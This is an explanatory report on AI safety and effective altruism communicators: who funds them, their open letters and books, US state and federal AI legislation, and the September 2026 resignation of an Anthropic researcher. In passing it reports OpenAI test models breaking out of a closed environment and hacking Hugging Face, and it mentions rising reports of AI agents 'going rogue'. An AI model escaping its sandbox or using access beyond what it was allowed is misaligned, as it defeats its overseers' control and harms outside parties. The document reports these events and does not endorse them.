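# AI safety and effective altruism communicators in the public and policy debate about frontier AI

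## Who the communicators are and what they argue for

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at any given time, and only a few companies build it. A fairly small group of people works to persuade others that these systems could do severe harm, including causing human extinction. They write newsletters and open letters, train reporters, pay video creators, brief legislators and occasionally resign publicly from AI companies. Here, "communicator" means anyone whose work is to bring arguments about AI risk to the press, the public or lawmakers.

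Most of the communicators come from AI safety, a field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Many also have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Their supporters think they gave officials and voters a necessary early warning. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, calls their organisations a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for rules that would handicap the United States against China, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Part of the dispute is about values, which evidence won't settle. The rest is about facts, namely who pays whom and whether any of the persuasion works.

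### Effective altruism and AI safety

The usual starting point for effective altruism is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer argued that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, as most people agree, then people should also make sacrifices to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which judges charities by the good they do rather than by their overheads. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. The philosopher Richard Chappell told AFP that the movement's big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

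Effective altruists came to AI through catastrophic risk, and their reasoning is mostly arithmetic. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. "Longtermists", who give great weight to future generations, also count everyone who would otherwise never be born, which makes the number enormous. This is why effective altruists are concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The weak point is that nobody can measure the "one in a million". Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, concedes that formal cost-effectiveness calculations help less with goals of this type (its example is bioterrorism) and that it relies on judgement there. The rationalists, a neighbouring online community, reached the same worry by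 their own route. Their central figure, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already arguing two decades ago that an AI much cleverer than people might kill everyone.

The AI safety and effective altruism communities overlap, but neither contains the other. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has received much more money for many years, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He is right about past funding, but the balance in 2026 is less clear. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, notes that Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, as a one-off surge. The two amounts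 are roughly equal before counting the foundation's other health grants.

Many people in AI safety reject the EA label. Neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, though Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, once published a post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's best-known donor, was convicted of fraud, which gave people a good reason to distance themselves from it. The movement's image is another reason. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32. "EA-linked" is therefore an imprecise description. It can refer to a grant, a former job, conference attendance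 or just shared ideas, and a grant is much better evidence of influence than conference attendance.

### What they ask for

The mildest demand is for transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The California law also protects whistleblowers.

A draft bill in the US House of Representatives from June 2026 would require companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the bill's threshold for catastrophe as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion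 in property damage, from a model that helps build a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. One safety group said even this bill did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Others want development itself to slow or stop. Amodei called in September 2026 for leading firms to slow down, though he heads one of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to agree to an international halt to development toward superintelligence, and groups such as PauseAI campaign in the streets for a pause. A disclosure law would do little to satisfy people who think only a halt is safe, and its supporters may be uncomfortable with talk of extinction. Communicators also disagree about method. Vitalik Buterin, the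 Ethereum co-founder whose fortune sustains the Future of Life Institute, has objected to the institute's turn to political action and would prefer open-source defensive technology, according to Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy* on the crypto news site COINTURK.

### The kinds of communicator

Press officers and outreach staff pitch stories and place advertisements. Newsletter writers reach a smaller audience that includes many journalists and congressional staff. Zvi Mowshowitz writes one of the best-known newsletters and advises a large donor on grants. *Transformer*, a newsletter about AI and politics, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and discloses this in its stories. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that trains and pays journalists to cover AI. Video creators reach people who read neither newsletters nor newspapers.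 Campaigners commission polls, draft bills and lobby.

Insiders have a credibility that the other communicators lack, because they have worked at the companies they warn about. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a post warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", which drew more than 100 million views. Chief executives also warn about AI, but their position is awkward because they are selling it.

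### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017). It took its present name in November 2025. It has helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its AI totals at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals are not a budget for persuasion, since they cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (growing the supply of people and organisations), and the large grants it mentions go to research, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

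The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away less money, but more visibly to communicators. Its donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Outside advisers, whom the fund calls recommenders, state for each applicant how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn decides in the same way how far to trust each adviser, software turns the two sets of judgements into proposed grants, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million for 2025, and about a fifth of it went to these groups:

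| Recipient | What it does | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI progress | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polls the public on AI and advocates regulation | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Argues for an international halt | $1,607,000 |
| Tarbell Center | Trains and pays journalists | $783,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies in Washington | $772,000 |
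| Encode | Campaigns for state and federal AI laws | $516,000 |

Some of this money is conditional. Nearly $1.4 million of the institute's $1.6 million was a pledge to match other people's donations. Two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were among that year's advisers, but their panel recommended only $46,000 for the institute. A different panel, which included Mowshowitz, recommended $1,561,000. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, acknowledges in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that advisers had no way to investigate every promising application seriously.

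The Future of Life Institute both gives grants and campaigns. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme after its founding in 2014, and Buterin's 2021 gift still provides most of its financial security. The institute's *Finances* shows that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Media and outreach made up about 30% of its spending excluding grants. The institute refuses money from AI companies and says that Buterin has no role in its decisions.

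These funders have ties to one another and to the AI companies. Tallinn sits on the institute's five-member board, and Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million about a decade ago. The couple's foundation put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, a stake worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. More money from AI wealth is on its way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Critics see this as an industry paying for its own critics. But a real slowdown would shrink the fortunes that pay the people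 asking for one, so the funding also creates an incentive against a slowdown. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the related worry that a crash in AI valuations would hit most of the field's donors at once.

### The policy fights

California's legislature acted first, passing state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter successor, Wiener's SB 53, on 29 September 2025. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI, and an attempt to attach such a ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it judged too burdensome. Eight days later Governor Kathy Hochul still signed New York's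 RAISE Act (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Skadden, a law firm, expected the act to take effect on 1 January 2027, but another firm's report, Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, gives 1 July 2027. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a federal draft that would override only those state laws that conflict with it. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the audits described above together with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would review their own technology and admit outside reviewers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now reworking the bill as the FRONTIER Act, which would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November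 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Researchers who study the press distinguish several kinds of influence. Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. After a month of front pages about burglary, more people will tell a pollster that crime is a top problem, even if burglaries fell. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. Roll Call's headline called the June 2026 House draft a bipartisan proposal, while Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) put the loss of protections first. Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it, so a voter can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries.

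Communicators could affect any of these, but so could many other things. In September 2026 Coxon resigned, and Amodei's essay on slowing down followed within days. Companies were reporting more cases of AI agents going rogue, and on the 28th OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Administration officials spent part of the month denouncing EA. These events gave editors ample reason to double their AI coverage without prompting from communicators. A *Politico* poll from around then found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Forlini suggests that the attacks on EA may have increased the worry they were meant to calm.

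Neither spending nor elections help show how much influence these communicators have. Coefficient Giving says it sped up its grants because AI was progressing quickly and AI companies' revenue was soaring. Those developments make news on their own, so spending and coverage would rise together even if the spending achieved nothing. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question did not separate fear of superintelligence from anger about electricity bills.

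The people best placed to judge the campaign's influence also have reasons to exaggerate it. Advocates need to show donors results, and their opponents need a powerful adversary. Sacks's accusation of an "industrial complex" assumes that the campaign worked. So does the praise from the geneticist Nadav Brandes, who told AFP that without the EA pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

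Stronger evidence of a communicator's influence has to rule out other causes. It could come from an experiment that shows a message to one random group and not to another, or from a paper trail linking an advocate's memo to a clause in a statute. But even a paper trail can mislead. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had New York's legislators rewrite the RAISE Act using the wording of SB 53, California's weaker law, and that they negotiated a few stronger measures back in. A New York campaigner can therefore claim only part of the credit for the final law, which was also shaped by the people behind SB 53 and by a governor who wanted a weaker bill.

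## Open letters, forecasts and books as news events

Most arguments about AI risk are not news. Yudkowsky's warnings are two decades old, so editors have no reason to run them as a story on any particular day. An open letter gives the argument a date and a list of signatories, and a book launch or a forecast with a year in its title does something similar. Communicators have used all three since 2023, in much the same way.

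### From a text to a headline

The organisers of an open letter write a short text and, before publishing it, recruit signatories whose names mean something to editors. The best-known example is the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, which staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories took no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student project at MIT, reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before its release.

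Organisers then often send reporters the text and the names under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so that several outlets have articles ready at once. After the release, signatories give interviews, and this is usually where the public first hears any reasons. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists interviews that researchers at one Cambridge centre gave after the pause letter to two BBC programmes, the BBC World Service, the Irish Times and The World. One of them explained on BBC radio's lunchtime news why he had signed.

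Open letters make news mostly because of who signs them. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence with no new data or argument, and it made headlines because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said of a later letter, "The names are the story." The signatories' standing also matters much more than their number. A 2025 statement against superintelligence has about a hundred times as many signatures as the 2026 letter from AI company staff, but Mowshowitz called the staff letter the most important in years.

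Timing also affects how much coverage a letter gets, but its effect is hard to separate from that of who signed, because organisers can choose when to publish. The pause letter came just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the staff letter came a week after a serious security incident. Both would probably have had less coverage in a quiet month.

The launch of an open letter can go wrong in several ways. In March 2023 someone shared the Future of Life Institute's embargoed pause letter on social media early, and people maliciously added false names to the list before the institute was ready. It spent part of launch week answering questions about supposed signatories who said they had never signed. For its own statement two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Another common problem is that a reporter turns a hedged request into a blunt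 headline. Organisers can do little about that except write a request plain enough to need no hedges.

| Statement | Organiser | What the signatories wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | At least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| Statement on AI extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The world to rank the risk with pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds at launch |
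| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly approves | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company staff, with help from two nonprofits | Tools for slowing AI development later, if necessary | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 five days later |

### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on companies to stop, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not do so quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, and by 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories.

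The companies did not pause, and a year later the Future of Life Institute wrote that the developers had shown that "their primary commitment is to speed". The institute had been more positive at six months. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The order of events doesn't show that the letter caused them, and politicians were also reacting to ChatGPT, which was less than four months old when the letter came out. The institute made a narrower, more believable claim within days of the letter's release, noting that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used it to press member states on AI ethics.

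The extinction statement said that preventing human extinction by AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but it called for no specific action. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed. The organisers had the modest aim of making the subject more respectable to discuss, as they explained in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong.

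There is some evidence that they succeeded. Shakeel Hashim, who ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked people in Washington what had set off the rise in political interest in AI safety, and they "overwhelmingly cited the CAIS letter". He acknowledges that the method is imperfect. His contacts were probably not a random sample of Washington, and people remember a vivid event more easily than a slow build-up. Still, he asked about causes, while the institute only lists subsequent events.

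### A scenario, a book and a call for a ban

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its own AI research and progress speeds up. The story has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, they race on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

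*AI 2027* had Kokotajlo's past at OpenAI, Alexander's large readership and many numbers in place of a list of signatories. Its authors also prepared the press, and *The New York Times* ran an article on publication day. The title was the best and worst part, because it gave journalists a date but could easily lead a casual reader to take an illustration for a prediction. Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. He has continued to publish forecasts, and after the 2026 staff letter he revised his odds for how the world will handle AI. That September he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents.

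Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers cannot choose what AI systems end up wanting, because they train the systems rather than design them part by part. In their view, a superhuman AI with even slightly alien aims would take the resources that people need to live, whichever company or country built it. They therefore want an international halt. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and other well-known people endorsed the book, and Yudkowsky and Soares urged supporters to order early because pre-orders count toward first-week sales. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

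A bestseller rank partly reflects how well a publisher and a community mobilise buyers, but it is weak evidence of how many readers change their minds. Still, a book can hold someone's attention for several hours, which a signed one-sentence statement can't. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, came to worry about extinction directly from reading the book, according to thezvi.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until the two conditions in the table hold. This was a much stronger demand than it had made in 2023. The institute sought a wider range of signatories this time. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction sentence, did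 not. When organisers make a stronger demand, they tend to lose the signatories whose names would most surprise an editor.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Seven days later 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI could soon speed up its own development until nobody understood or controlled the results, and that competition kept companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

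Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The launch-day list, copied by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic signatories, resigned six weeks later. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

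In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, identified the careful drafting choices that made it possible for so many people to sign. The letter asked for preparation and left the decision to slow down for later, used the word "pace" instead of "pause", and never said outright how bad things could get. Soares went through the letter clause by clause and thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" but evasive. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not open their joint statement with the better commutes it could bring. He wanted the sentence about buying time to say "stop". Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought that "stop" would have driven away many signatories. Mowshowitz is probably right, in which case Soares's version would have received less news coverage.

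Not every news outlet reported the signatories' request precisely. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff were demanding a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*'s *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more exactly that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told her that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

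Besides the pacing letter, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) counted four other proposals from industry leaders in the two weeks to 28 July. One was a letter supporting open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), for which Nvidia's chief executive had recruited Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg published his case for spreading powerful AI widely on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter.

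Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, treats this as part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists to exploit the Hugging Face incident, and traces the two groups' funding and staff to the movement. The funding link is real, since Encode publicly lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters. Seven days is a short time to collect 1,134 signatures across rival firms, so some of the groundwork may well predate the incident. But that would mean the signatories were already worried, which weakens the idea that anyone manufactured their alarm. The organisers also acknowledged the help, so the letter was not astroturfing, the practice of passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. The Stanford Review does show that professional campaigners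 supported the staff protest, a fact missing from news reports that quoted only the researchers.

### Are the letters advertisements?

Brian Merchant, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist, argued in 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested a second motive, noting that social media companies had asked for regulation and were then included when lawmakers wrote it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" that drew attention away from harms already happening. Scientific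 American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* uses the phrase "glorified press releases".

The charge fits some letters much better than others. It fits the pause letter badly, because no executive from the leading AI companies supported it and it aimed to stop them training their next models. Musk is a possible exception, since he reportedly began backing a competitor to ChatGPT soon afterwards and would have benefited from a rival's pause. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, made a subtler objection in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real concerns, though not in the way the letter implied. A letter can exaggerate what AI can do without any company being involved. The institute replied that it might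 be wrong about how near human-level AI was, but the stakes were too high to bet on that.

The extinction statement fits the charge best. Three chief executives signed it, and it committed them to nothing.

*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to judge. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but a few days later Axios reported that he credited OpenAI's researchers. The difference matters because a company editing its own staff's petition is closer to public relations. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the signatories "could just stop". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) went further and argued that chief scientists and co-founders should give up open letters, since they have the standing to propose a date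 or draft criteria. It also guessed that people outside the industry would hear "competitive pressure" as a polite way of saying that nobody wants to stop making money.

There are decent replies to the claim that AI companies use fear as marketing. Mowshowitz argues that if they did, they would not discourage employees from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees would not have to resign to do it. His evidence is thin (interviews about extinction risk tend to come from former staff), and it doesn't explain why management endorsed this particular letter. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the growing alarm. This is better evidence, because pausing training is expensive. None of this rules out mixed motives, since a chief executive can be sincerely frightened by something that also impresses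 investors.

### Are signatures a poll?

An open letter with thousands of signatures may not reflect a consensus, because organisers choose whom to ask and people sign for their own reasons. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter and heard from 37 of them. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line", and another had not read all of it. They signed anyway to get the attention of regulators, the public or the developers, and most presumably knew how reporters would interpret their signatures.

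A signature on a long letter is weak evidence that the signatory believes its contents. A signature on a one-sentence statement is stronger evidence, because there is less to disagree with. Even then, the number of signatures gives no information about the researchers who declined or were never asked.

On launch day, Andrew Trask compared the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with LinkedIn's staff numbers. His tally, which Mowshowitz reproduces, found that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The figures are rough because the Google signatories include people outside DeepMind, and the full list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as scientists. The other 96% shouldn't be counted as opponents, since many would have had only hours to see the letter. Mowshowitz adds that far more than 4% of the most senior people signed.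 Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous, which suggests that some thought signing carried a risk and also prevents outsiders from checking them.

Surveys are another way to measure expert opinion. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about extinction or similarly severe outcomes. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Only about one in six of those contacted replied, so the survey has its own selection problem, though the researchers didn't choose whom to contact based on their views about AI risk. The answers support the extinction statement more than its critics allow, since a 5% chance of catastrophe would justify treating prevention as a priority. They don't show that most experts expect AI to cause human extinction, as a reader might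 conclude from the list of famous signatories.

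## The Coxon resignation of September 2026, step by step

When Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, few people outside the AI companies had heard of him. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. By the end of that week, the heads of several rival companies had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Coxon's supporters see him as a worried researcher who said in public what his colleagues say in private, while his critics see a publicity operation by effective altruists with Coxon as its face. Much of this can be checked, because many of the disputed facts have a recorded date or time.

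### Before the thread

Coxon, who is British, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a schoolboy and studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He had known the argument that AI is an existential risk since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. But *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile republished by Hindustan Times, reports that a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" and that a friend who thought pretraining was dangerous tried and failed to talk him out of it. Earlier in 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for safety.

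Coxon resigned during a week of anxiety about AI. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and on Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept growing this fast. He also called for a coordinated slowdown. On the day Coxon quit, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as the Polish outlet RMF24 noted in *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

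### 8 September: the interview and the thread

The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon on Tuesday 8 September, and he posted his thread 18 minutes later, in the evening Pacific time. Some reports date the thread to the 9th because it was already Wednesday further east. In the interview he said that people across the industry had begun to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the push toward models that improve themselves, and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but, as Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarised his argument, he believed no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

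The thread was blunter, opening with the charge that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. It then predicted systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. The third post contained the line that became the headline, saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press had expressed fear to him in private. Indulge Express reproduced these remarks in *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

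The later posts got less attention, although they contain most of the argument. Coxon addressed why people who believe this keep building. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He was hopeful about an agreement between American companies but much more pessimistic about preventing a global race, which he thought might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried the entire thread in Turkish. The last post asked researchers at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who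 warned 'AI could kill us all'* quoted it.

Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes, three well-known safety advocates had reposted him: Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The 14th person to repost him was Max Nadeau, who works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, according to *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), on the conservative news site Townhall.

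### 9 to 11 September: the replies

On Wednesday Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making sure it does what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also posted a thread in support. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written by ContentGrip for public relations staff, argues that these colleagues did more damage to the company's image than Coxon did. That seems right, since they were senior, still employed there and specialists in the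 subject, whereas Anthropic could probably have waited out a complaint from a junior employee who had barely arrived.

A third endorsement, from Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", carries less weight. Some reports described Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had left the company in late August. He and Coxon had also been on the same British olympiad team.

On the Wednesday, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, however, and could benefit if fear raises AI share prices in general. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The same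 day, Bret Baier asked him on Fox News whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all." *Wired*, CBS and MSNBC also featured him within two days of the thread.

Politicians reacted almost as fast. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread.

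### 12 September: Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the US government and the leading American companies to coordinate on limiting how fast AI develops. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, described the essay as a plan to keep building. Paddo thought that if Amodei agreed with Coxon, the two had disagreed about whether to stay and build anyway, not about the facts.

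Other leaders were not persuaded. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg also argued against a broad slowdown. President Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

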